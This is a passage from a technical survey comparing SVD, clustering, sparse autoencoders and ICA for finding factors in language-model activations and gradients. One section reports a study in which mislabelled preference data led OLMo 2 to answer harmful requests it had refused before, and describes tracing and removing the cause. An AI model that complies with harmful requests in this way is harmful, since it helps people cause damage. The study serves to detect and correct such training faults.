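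Varimax rotation works only if the columns of true coefficients are close to perpendicular, so factors should rarely occur together or, if the data are centred first, should be roughly uncorrelated. The coefficients must also be uneven, with most near zero and a few large. If they are independent and Gaussian, the method has no basis for preferring one rotation over another, a limit that independent component analysis shares. Keeping too few components loses part of the space the factors span, while keeping too many lets noise into the rotation. Varimax also returns only as many factors as there are components, so it cannot separate three features that lie in a plane.

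One can also apply varimax to V to favour directions that involve few of the original coordinates. On MLP activations, this would take into account the neuron basis, which SVD ignores, and should help if each factor involves only a few neurons. On randomly projected gradients it would be pointless, because every coordinate is a random mixture of parameters. Matena and Raffel do not rotate their SVD components, so a weak result for their SVD baselines could mean that the factors lie outside the space SVD found, or only that the SVD axes do not line up with the factors.

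## Comparison with clustering

Clustering avoids the problem of choosing axes by giving each example only one component. The k-means algorithm repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its examples, until the groups stop changing. Like SVD, it approximates the matrix M by a product of smaller matrices. *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization* (Bauckhage, 2015) gives the proof for k-means and credits several earlier papers with the same observation.

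### K-means as a factorisation

With examples as rows, k-means looks for

M ≈ ZC

In k-means, the k rows of C are the cluster centres. Each row of Z represents one example, with a 1 in the column for that example's cluster and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Z by C therefore replaces each example with its cluster's centre. In SVD, UΣ takes the place of Z and Vᵀ takes the place of C, so each example can combine all the components. Unlike singular directions, which are orthogonal, k-means centres can lie at any angle to one another.

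K-means approximates M by ZC, where Z assigns each example to a cluster and the rows of C are the cluster centroids. ZC has rank at most k, so by the Eckart–Young theorem k clusters can never fit M better than k SVD components. SVD describes each example with k numbers instead of a single cluster label. Its better fit is therefore guaranteed, and is not evidence that its directions are closer than the centroids to the model's factors.

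The single coefficient also changes what "top examples" means. Every member of a cluster has a coefficient of 1, so Matena and Raffel rank members by closeness to the centre. This picks out the most typical members, whereas the top examples of an SVD component are the most extreme. K-means results can also depend on the starting centres, because the algorithm may stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution.

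### Principal components as relaxed clusters

For a given assignment of examples to clusters, the best centres are the cluster means. Let H be Z with each column divided by the square root of its cluster's size, so that every column has length 1. The columns are perpendicular because no example belongs to two clusters. On centred data M̄, the squared error is then

‖M̄‖² − ‖HᵀM̄‖²

K-means aims to maximise the second term, which is hard because each column of H may contain only zero and one other value. *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (Ding and He, 2004) drops that restriction and allows any perpendicular columns of length 1. PCA solves this relaxed problem, and the solution is the columns of U with the largest singular values. For k clusters, only k − 1 components matter, because one combination of H's columns gives every example the same value, and centring has already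 removed anything that combination could explain.

The relaxation also implies that the error of any clustering into k clusters is at least the total variance minus the sum of the first k − 1 squared singular values. On internet newsgroup posts, *Principal component analysis and effective K-means clustering* (2004) found that such lower bounds were within 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the optimal values.

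In the four-row worked example, one component accounts for all the variance, so the bound for two clusters is zero, and k-means reaches it. The first column of U is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and its signs put rows 1 and 3 in one group and rows 2 and 4 in the other.

The relaxed solution doesn't assign examples to clusters. *Large-Margin Metric Learning for Partitioning Problems* (2013) describes the relaxation as dropping the requirement that the solution take a finite number of distinct values. Suppose four examples lie on a line at −3, −1, 1 and 3. One component reproduces them exactly, so the bound for two clusters is again zero. But the best two clusters have centres at −2 and 2 and leave a squared error of 4, out of a total sum of squares of 20. The component's coefficients are evenly spaced, so they don't indicate a cluster boundary at zero.

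With k ≥ 3 clusters, any rotation of the k − 1 columns solves the relaxed problem equally well. Ding and He's result therefore connects the clusters to the space that the components span, but does not justify interpreting the first component as the first cluster.

### Clusters of confident predictions

Michaud and colleagues used spectral clustering on gradients to find a language model's skills. This method closely resembles the relaxation above because it computes leading eigenvectors from a table of similarities, then runs k-means on them. They divided their 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters. Most clusters involved predicting one token, usually for a coherent reason, and a few followed a more abstract rule, such as predicting the next number in a sequence. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained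 commas after phrases like "A few moments later".

These assessments came from reading the clusters, but Michaud and colleagues also tested clustering on a problem where the correct groups were known. They trained a small network on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of −1.4. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. But the cluster sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.1, so some examples were probably put in the wrong cluster, even though each belonged to exactly one subtask.

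Marks and colleagues extended the approach to 100,000 tokens. Spectral clustering was impractical at that scale, so they ran k-means directly on the projected gradients. They treated each cluster as a behaviour to explain and traced the internal features that contributed to the correct predictions across its members. In this way they found thousands of circuits without specifying any behaviour in advance.

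Both teams used only tokens that the model predicted with low loss. Michaud and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 nats. Marks and colleagues used the same limit in some experiments and 0.3 nats in others. At the higher limit, the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 74 per cent. Michaud and colleagues chose low-loss tokens because a model that cannot predict a token may have no mechanism for doing so, which leaves nothing to cluster. They also suspected that tokens with very low loss were more likely to be monogenic, as clustering requires.

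The restriction keeps tokens with a loss near zero, which are the most common kind, but excludes those with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, which account for most of the average loss in Michaud and colleagues' measurements. It would also exclude the review of the beautiful, boring film. If the model gives "Negative" a probability of 70 per cent, the loss is 0.36 nats even when "Negative" is correct, so the review fails both limits. A method that allows several components per example would add the most in mixed cases like this one.

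### Recovering known groups and training specialists

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, use clusters to make a model's attempts at a problem more varied. A model trained on several problem-solving strategies often commits to one, so repeated attempts fail in the same way. Wu et al. train a separate model for each strategy, or one model with a prefix that selects the strategy, and divide the attempts evenly between the strategies.

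One experiment tested whether gradients could identify strategies without labels, using solutions to mathematics problems by two "teacher" models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The gradient of each solution's log-probability was computed under a third model, Qwen2.5-Base with 1.5 billion parameters. Random projection reduced the dimension of the gradients before they were clustered. The clusters matched the teachers with an F1 score of 98.7 per cent, where F1 combines the purity and completeness of the clusters.

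This result is impressive, but the problem was favourable because there were only two groups and the difference between them could affect every sentence of a solution. A method could separate the teachers by phrasing or layout without finding any difference in how the model processes the mathematics. Rosser cites the score as confirmation that gradient clustering reliably recovers functional groupings, a broader claim than Wu and colleagues tested.

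They also clustered a mathematics dataset with no known groups. Compared with standard training, training on those clusters improved the chance of at least one success in several attempts by up to 10 per cent. This suggests that the clusters were useful, but it is weak evidence that they were meaningful, because on a separate arithmetic puzzle, dividing the training data at random sometimes helped too, although less than dividing it by the true strategy.

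Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) apply SVD before k-means in *GradientSpace*. They train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, on 5 per cent of the data, then compute the SVD of its gradients on a validation set. They try keeping enough components to cover between 80 and 95 per cent of the gradients' total squared length, run k-means on the resulting coefficients, and choose the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. They use the resulting centres as the starting point for clustering the full dataset. Finally, they train one specialist adapter per cluster and a small classifier that sends each new question to a specialist.

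SVD is well suited to reducing the data before k-means clustering. K-means depends only on distances, which do not change when the axes are rotated, so individual singular directions need not correspond to factors. The retained space only needs to contain the differences between the groups.

Sridharan and colleagues compared their method with several others, including ELREA, which clusters randomly projected gradients and combines the answers of several specialists. The table gives accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B on a mixture of finance, fiction, code and mathematics, and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

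| Method | Mixed data | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all the data | 48.1% | 28.4% |
| Specialists for random groups | 38.3% | 24.3% |
| Specialists for clusters of similar text | 53.3% | 32.9% |
| ELREA | 56.2% | 41.8% |
| GradientSpace | 59.1% | 46.8% |

The poor result for random groups suggests that the gain here does not come from splitting the data alone. Sridharan and colleagues attribute the advantage over ELREA to the SVD starting point, but ELREA also shortens its gradients and uses several specialists per question instead of one, and any of these differences could be responsible.

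On the mixed data, the method found seven clusters, which did not simply match the four subjects. One combined programming words such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate". Such mixtures would make sense if gradients reflect how a model handles a text, but their frequent words are not enough to establish that the examples share a mechanism.

### Surfacing unwanted behaviour

Clustering can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied what OLMo 2, an open language model, learned from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each test prompt, they ran the responses from before and after this training through the earlier model and took the difference between their average activations. They did the same for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair. They then built a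 table of the cosines between these differences, with a row for each prompt and a column for each training pair, and clustered both rows and columns with Ward's method, which starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the squared error.

In one sample of 350 prompts and 350 training pairs, some clusters showed harmless changes, such as the later model starting to put headings in bold. Another contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier model refused and the later one answered. Xiao and Aranguri traced part of this change to the fact that adding an innocuous instruction, such as a word limit, made the later model more likely to comply. The matching training pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer preferred over a refusal.

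Xiao and Aranguri confirmed the cause by retraining. They averaged the activation differences for 150 prompts that showed the behaviour and used the average to rank all 378,341 training pairs. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent, and swapping their labels reduced them by 78 per cent. This is strong evidence for the ranking, but they built the ranking after they had recognised the behaviour. Clustering helped by grouping the relevant examples so that a person could notice them.

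A separate cluster held training pairs that correctly preferred refusal, and these had negative cosines with the same prompts. An SVD of the table might well have placed the two kinds of training pair at opposite ends of one component. This would show that the two kinds push the model in opposite directions, which separate cluster labels do not show.

### What explained variance can show

Some comparisons judge clusters by how much of the variance their centres explain, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, has marked a claim from one such comparison as no longer true. The claim was that cluster centres explained up to 90 per cent of the variance in a language model's activations, and that sparse autoencoders appeared to need more than 100 active features per token to match this. The original calculation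 had used a different definition of explained variance, and correcting this changed the results considerably. It had also not subtracted the mean, but this barely mattered.

The share of variance that clustering explains can depend heavily on how the share is defined. In the earlier example of a massive activation, one entry of 960 holds 91 per cent of the variance. Suppose the cluster centres capture that entry perfectly and nothing else. Dividing the total error by the total variance and subtracting the result from one gives 91 per cent explained, while calculating the share for each entry and averaging gives 0.1 per cent.

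Even with an agreed definition, the share of variance explained is not enough to tell whether clusters exist. If examples are spread evenly along a line, dividing it into k equal segments explains 1 − 1/k² of the variance. Ten clusters therefore explain 99 per cent, although there are no groups and only one graded factor. Real groups can also explain very little of the variance. If two equally common groups have centres 10 units apart, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 960 entries, the centres explain only about 2.5 per cent. A boundary halfway between them would still separate the groups almost perfectly.

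Explained variance measures how well a set of components reconstructs the data. A more informative check on clusters would compare their explained variance with that of clusters fitted to artificial data with the same covariance but no groups. If the two values are similar, the fit is not evidence of separate groups. A large difference would suggest that groups exist, but only changing the model could show that it uses them.

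### One dominant cause or several graded ones

Clustering suits data in which one factor dominates each example. When two equally common factors lie 60 degrees apart and never occur together, SVD returns their sum and difference, but k-means can recover both factors exactly. K-means also tolerates a few examples that contain both factors. With two perpendicular factors, 100 examples of each alone and ten containing both, SVD's directions are 45 degrees from the factors. The best two clusters put all ten mixed examples in one group, so one centre matches its factor exactly and the other is about 5 degrees off.

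SVD works better than clustering when most examples combine several factors in varying amounts. Suppose praise in a set of reviews varies evenly from 0 to 2 and boredom from 0 to 1, independently and in perpendicular directions. With enough reviews, SVD after centring recovers both directions and gives each review a score on each. The best two clusters divide the reviews into those with more praise and those with less, and do not capture boredom. Adding clusters helps only slowly, because ten independent factors that are each present or absent produce 1,024 combinations. K-means would need a centre for every combination to describe them fully, whereas SVD after centring needs only ten components. Those components match individual factors only if the factors are perpendicular and differ in variance.

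Real data probably contain both examples that fit one group and examples that mix several factors. K-means is a sensible first choice for confidently predicted tokens or solutions from two distinct teachers. But it gives each example a single label, which discards information that SVD can keep when a review mixes praise with complaint, though the SVD axes may need rotating before anyone can interpret them.

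## Comparison with sparse dictionaries and independent components

K-means describes each example with one component, while SVD uses all of its components. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) falls in between, using only a few directions from a large dictionary for each example. Independent component analysis (ICA) works within the same space as SVD and changes only the axes. Comparing SVD with SAEs and ICA helps show whether SVD's difficulties come from having too few directions or from orienting them wrongly.

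### From a linear autoencoder to a sparse one

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, called a code, and then rebuilds the input from the code. The simplest kind, a linear autoencoder, computes the code z = W_enc x and the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec z. Training adjusts the two matrices to reduce the squared error between x and x̂.

A linear autoencoder with k code entries places every reconstruction in the same k-dimensional space, so by the Eckart–Young theorem its error cannot be lower than that of an SVD with k components. If the columns of Vₖ are the first k singular directions, setting W_enc = RVₖᵀ and W_dec = VₖR⁻¹ reaches this minimum for any invertible k × k matrix R. On centred data, a fully trained linear autoencoder therefore learns the same space as PCA, but not necessarily the same axes, because any basis of that space gives the same error.

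A linear autoencoder with more code entries than input dimensions could simply copy its input. An SAE avoids this by limiting how much of the code it uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the average over examples of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W_dec are the SAE's directions, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the code's entries, which are never negative because of the ReLU. A larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

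The penalty also distorts the entries that remain. Suppose an example is exactly one of the SAE's directions, with length 1, so that the right coefficient is 1. Training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, which is too small. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of the code:

z = TopKₖ(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

For GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 entries, Delisle and Tan use 3,072 directions and keep at most 64 per token.

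An SAE can therefore have more directions than dimensions, the directions need not be perpendicular, and they can be added to a reconstruction but not subtracted from it. The earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows why this can help. SVD has only two directions for the three features. An SAE can use the features themselves as the columns of W_dec and the rows of W_enc, with zero offsets. An example of the first feature gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before ReLU and 1, 0 and 0 after it. The SAE recovers all three features exactly, each with its own top examples.

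Sparsity is still an assumption, and it can make an SAE separate factors incorrectly. Suppose every review that complains about subtitles is of a foreign film, but many reviews of foreign films do not complain about subtitles. If the model represents the two factors by perpendicular unit vectors f (foreign film) and s (subtitle complaint), reviews with the complaint are represented by f + s and other foreign-film reviews by f. An SAE with directions f and s needs two active entries to represent f + s. With directions f and (f + s)/√2, it needs only one, and the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. The foreign-film direction would then be inactive on the foreign-film reviews that complain about subtitles, a problem researchers call feature absorption.

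### Training, data and random seeds

SVD has almost no settings, whereas training an SAE requires choosing the number of directions, the sparsity and the learning rate. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over a fifth as much computing as the training of GPT-3. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the saved activations filled roughly 20 pebibytes.

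Delisle and Tan train each SAE on five million activations. A table with one vector per example is much smaller. The film-review matrix, for example, has 60,000 rows. A small dictionary needs less data, but rare factors may still have too few examples for training to find them.

SVD always gives the same directions for the same matrix, apart from their signs and any ties between singular values. SAE training starts from random directions and can end with a different dictionary each time. Delisle and Tan count a direction as shared if a second run contains a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. Across ten models, between 47 and 66 per cent of directions met this standard.

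The directions that mattered most to the language model were often the least reproducible, as the earlier figures for Pythia-160M showed. Delisle and Tan explain this by the many ways in which an SAE can rebuild the first principal component. Let v be its direction and u any perpendicular direction, both of length 1, and consider two SAE directions at an angle θ on either side of v:

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u, d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

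Adding them cancels u, so for any positive a,

av = (a / (2 cos θ)) (d₊ + d₋)

The reconstruction is perfect for every u and every θ below 90 degrees. SVD would return v itself, but a TopK SAE with 64 entries available gains little by using one direction instead of two, so each run can find a different solution. Switching off d₊ alone also leaves a large unwanted amount of u behind, which makes d₊ look important to the model.

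An L1 penalty does distinguish between the solutions. At 60 degrees, the two coefficients sum to 2a, whereas a single direction along v needs a coefficient of only a. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important directions that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, and reconstruction hardly changed. But over the whole dictionary the share rose only from 46 to 57 per cent, so most of the disagreement between runs has some other cause.

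### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

Delisle and Tan also measured how much this extra flexibility improves accuracy. They allowed each method 64 coefficients per token and calculated the share of variance left unexplained, ignoring the first principal component because massive activations dominate it. Fixed PCA used the next 64 components for every token. A second version of PCA chose the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token. The last column of the table shows how much of the SAE's improvement over fixed PCA this per-token choice provides on its own.

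| Model | Fixed PCA | PCA chosen per token | TopK SAE | Share of improvement from choosing per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 45% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 57% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 31% |

The SAE's advantage does not contradict the Eckart–Young theorem, which applies only when every example uses the same 64 directions. PCA can also use different directions for each token, with no training beyond the original decomposition. Choosing directions per token accounts for nearly half of the improvement on GPT-2 and about a quarter on Llama, where the rest comes from replacing the principal directions with the SAE's dictionary.

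That remaining gain combines better directions with a larger pool, because the SAE has four times as many directions as the model has dimensions. The better directions probably explain most of it, judging by another of Delisle and Tan's experiments. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, the unexplained share was 0.149 with 3,072 directions and 0.176 with 1,536. Halving the dictionary again would leave as many directions as the model has dimensions, and the unexplained share would have to more than double in that step to match the 0.36 of PCA with components chosen per token.

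The number of coefficients understates how much information is needed by the two methods that choose directions for each token, because their choices must also be recorded. Specifying 64 directions out of 3,072 takes about 7 bits per coefficient, and specifying 64 out of 767 principal components takes about 5. Fixed PCA needs no extra bits because it uses the same components for every token. This difference matters for compression, but less for interpretation, where the choice of directions is informative.

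The comparison also gives PCA a small advantage. Both versions include the first principal component without using any coefficients for it, while the SAE has to use some of its 64. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training, the SAE's unexplained share on Qwen fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The other models improved by no more than about 5 per cent.

PCA can also help an SAE by whitening its input, which gives the principal components equal variance and stops the SAE from concentrating on the largest. Delisle and Tan cite a November 2025 paper by Saraswatula and Klindt, which found that whitening made reconstruction worse but improved sparse probing, a test of whether a simple classifier can detect a known concept from just a few components. In Delisle and Tan's own test on Qwen, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39 per cent but raised the total error to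 2.4 times its previous value. The setting with the lowest total error is therefore not always the best for finding concepts.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether accurate reconstruction means that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right directions. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active entries, to match how the data was made.

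When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three kinds control sparsity less strictly, such as by limiting the average number of active entries across a batch instead of the number for each example. They explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. SVD would have explained little of the variance and recovered few of the features. The features point in random directions, so the variance is spread almost evenly, and random matrix theory suggests that 20 components would explain only about 25 per cent of it.

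In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Even 7 per cent is 224 features, whereas SVD can return at most 100 directions in 100 dimensions. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping that an SAE will list everything a model represents, but it does not make SVD a better choice on data like these.

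On real activations, where the correct features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that were partly random. One version kept its directions fixed at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, called soft-frozen, the directions were trained too, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives typical results at around 160 active entries for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

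| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing with one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging to SAEs than they first appear, because training could still change soft-frozen directions considerably. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting point leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, so the direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.02. When the directions were fully fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

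The exception was sparse probing, where an SAE with completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as its trained counterpart. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of directions inflates the score, because some of the 73,728 will happen to track almost any concept. SVD has at most 2,304 components in the same layer, so an SAE can beat it at probing partly because it has 32 times as many candidates. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Their results are equally a reason not to accept SVD components merely because they have plausible descriptions.

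### Exchanging SVD and an SAE in one pipeline

A fairer comparison changes only the decomposition. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* while trying to split a steering vector into its parts. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often compute it by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, and the result usually mixes several themes.

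The method pairs each activation from the first set with a similar one from the second and subtracts them, giving a large table of differences. An SAE with only 16 directions, about four of them active at a time, then decomposes the table. To interpret a direction, the method adds it to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions, and a separate language model describes how the answers change. Automated checks discard directions that are irrelevant to the first set of texts, don't reliably produce the described effect, or duplicate another direction.

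For the SVD version, Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the SAE with the first 16 singular directions. Because the signs are arbitrary, they tested each direction with both signs, which gave 32 candidates. They compared the methods on medical texts and on a safety dataset, using two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The main score measures how similar a direction's effects are across 128 different questions. Among the directions that passed the checks, SVD had a higher average score than the SAE in five of the eight settings. The SAE produced slightly more usable directions, 36 in total compared with 29 for SVD. Drawing 16 rows at random from the table of differences produced only 13 in total across the eight settings.

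The methods separated when Hiramatsu and colleagues increased the number of directions, which they tried on the safety data at one layer of Qwen.

| Number of directions | Usable SAE directions | Usable SVD directions | SAE score | SVD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 18 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 128 | 33 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The SAE's themes became more specific as its dictionary grew, because a larger SAE learns a new dictionary and can divide a broad theme into narrower ones. Adding components to SVD did not have this effect, because it leaves the existing directions unchanged. If the first component blends two themes, adding more components will not separate them.

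Small differences in these counts mean little. SVD went from eight usable directions to seven when the number of candidates rose from 32 to 64, even though the 64 included the original 32. The checks compare candidates with one another and rely on language models, whose judgements vary, and Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check those judgements against. A gap of 33 to 11 is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but it comes from a single layer and dataset.

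On the safety data, the SAE tended to find specific harms, such as hacking and human trafficking, while SVD's directions included empathy, legal compliance and public places. This may be partly because the two methods treat signs differently. Each row is an unsafe activation minus a safe one, and an SAE's non-negative code can only add directions to build that difference. Flipping a row's sign doesn't change SVD's directions, so they don't depend on which activation was unsafe.

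### Choosing axes by non-Gaussianity

When the true factors have equal variance, SVD alone cannot distinguish them from a rotated version. Independent component analysis distinguishes them by the shape of the distribution of coefficients, which SVD does not use.

ICA first centres and whitens the data, which replaces the coefficients UΣ with √m U. Any rotation of the whitened coefficients leaves them uncorrelated and equal in variance, so variance can't determine which axes to use. ICA instead picks the rotation that makes the coefficients least Gaussian, because a mixture of independent quantities is generally more Gaussian than the quantities themselves.

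Excess kurtosis makes this concrete. For a coefficient with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian and large when most values are small and a few are extreme. If s₁ and s₂ are independent factors with the same excess kurtosis κ, an axis at an angle φ between them has excess kurtosis

κ (cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ)

This equals κ when the axis lies along either factor and κ/2 halfway between them. If praise for the photography and complaints about the pacing each appear in a random 10 per cent of reviews, both factors have an excess kurtosis of about 5.1, while their sum and difference have about 2.6. SVD may return the sum and difference, but ICA will rotate them back to the factors. Undoing the whitening then gives the factors' directions in the original space, where they can lie at any angle to one another.

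Varimax does nearly the same thing when applied to U. The columns of U have length 1 under any rotation, so the second term in the varimax formula is constant and varimax maximises the sum of fourth powers. On centred data, this makes it a form of ICA that maximises kurtosis. Liu and Han instead use the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which grows more slowly than a fourth power, so it is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

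Like varimax, ICA cannot separate three features in a plane, or factors whose coefficients are Gaussian. The coefficients of a graded factor, such as how warmly a review is written, may be roughly Gaussian. Kurtosis also cannot distinguish a factor that is either present or absent from a Gaussian one if the factor appears in about 21 per cent of examples, because its excess kurtosis is then zero.

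Liu and Han applied ICA to a million residual stream activations at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The standard algorithm converged at only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling the activations to length 1 and accepting a fit once 95 per cent of components had converged raised this to 10. For the layers that still failed, they retried with fewer components. ICA takes less compute than training an SAE, but it needs more care than SVD because it doesn't always converge.

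They then compared ICA with PCA, public SAEs and another dictionary method on sparse probing, averaged over eight datasets. They split each ICA or PCA component into a positive and a negative half so that the classifier could use each separately. ICA clearly outperformed PCA on all three models and was competitive with the SAEs. This is the most useful result here for judging SVD. ICA cannot have more components than the space has dimensions, so its advantage over PCA did not come from having more components to choose from, which is the problem Korznikov and colleagues identified for SAEs. ICA probably did better because the same space contains better axes than the ones PCA finds, although scaling the activations to length 1 may also have helped.

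Liu and Han also removed the components most closely linked to a topic and measured how much this disrupted detection of that topic and of others. ICA did better than the SAEs with a small or moderate number of components removed, and the SAEs matched or outperformed it with more removed. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings.

As a direct test of interpretability, experts described 150 randomly sampled ICA components and were highly confident in 127 of their descriptions. For each of these 127 components, a second expert wrote new sentences that should or should not activate it, and found 121 descriptions supported and 6 partly supported. Some components corresponded to words such as "after", and others to scientific citations or the language of video games. This test is more demanding than reading the examples that activate a component most, but it was not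 applied to PCA components, so it does not show how much the rotation improved interpretability.

Looking for non-Gaussian directions also favours narrow patterns. Liu and Han found that components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer preceding tokens to become active, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component that responds to one word is easy to describe, but a behavioural factor may depend on the whole review. SVD favours the directions with the most variance and ICA favours the least Gaussian ones, but these are not necessarily the directions that most affect the model's answer.

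### Sparse decompositions of gradients

There is much less work on sparse decompositions of gradients. Two projects from early 2026 come closest to a comparison with SVD-G.

ELROND, by Skierś, Trzciński and Deja, applies both PCA and SAEs to per-sample gradients from image-generating diffusion models and turns the resulting directions into controls for visual attributes. Rosser describes it as the nearest relative of *Gradient Atoms*. Each decomposition uses gradients from different images generated for the same prompt, so ELROND looks for ways those images can vary. SVD-G uses a similar calculation for a different task, which is to look for behaviour that recurs across different inputs.

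Rosser's own method, Gradient Atoms, is closer to SVD-G. Rosser took a Gemma-3 4B model fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs, using a LoRA adapter with 2.2 million parameters, and computed the gradient of the loss on each pair. Rosser then projected the gradients onto 50 curvature eigenvectors for each of the adapter's 136 modules, which left 6,800 numbers per pair. After the curvature correction and scaling described earlier, Rosser used sparse dictionary learning to find 500 directions, or "atoms", so that each gradient is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. The whole process took about 25 minutes.

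Rosser scores each atom's coherence by taking the 20 documents that use it most and averaging the cosine similarities between their original gradients. Of the 500 atoms, 43 scored above 0.1 and 5 above 0.5. The top five covered short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. The atoms mostly grouped documents by type of task rather than subject. Some tasks had several atoms, including grammar with three and code with five. Rosser regards most of the 457 atoms that scored 0.1 or lower as noise or overly broad mixtures.

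To test whether the atoms affect behaviour, Rosser converted five of them back into parameter changes and added or subtracted different amounts. The table gives the percentage of test answers that showed the behaviour.

| Atom | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
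| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent is impressive because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce well-formed lists. The decreases are weaker evidence, since almost any change large enough to damage the model would reduce a specific behaviour. Rosser reports that the model became incoherent under the largest changes to the yes-or-no atom. The atom for bulleted lists barely passed the coherence threshold of 0.1, so an atom with a low score can still have an effect, and some of the 457 discarded atoms might be useful.

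Rosser did not run an SVD or PCA control, so these results do not show that sparsity was necessary. The comparison would have been unusually direct because the two methods would have differed only in sparsity and in whether the directions had to be perpendicular. The dictionary has 500 atoms in 6,800 dimensions, so SVD could have returned as many components, and the coefficients can have either sign in both methods.

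The closest experiment to a direct comparison with SVD is one in which Rosser varied the sparsity penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom was active on about 2,500 of the 5,000 documents, and about 20 atoms had a coherence above 0.1. With the usual penalty of 0.1, a typical atom was active on about 100 documents, and 43 atoms had a coherence above 0.1. At 1.0, every coefficient was zero. Sparsity therefore seems to help up to a point, but even the densest dictionary contained three atoms with a coherence above 0.5, compared with five at the usual setting, so SVD might have found some of the same strong task types. A fair test would also need to include gradients without the curvature correction, because the correction removes most of the differences in size that SVD uses to rank its components.

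## A test against features known in advance

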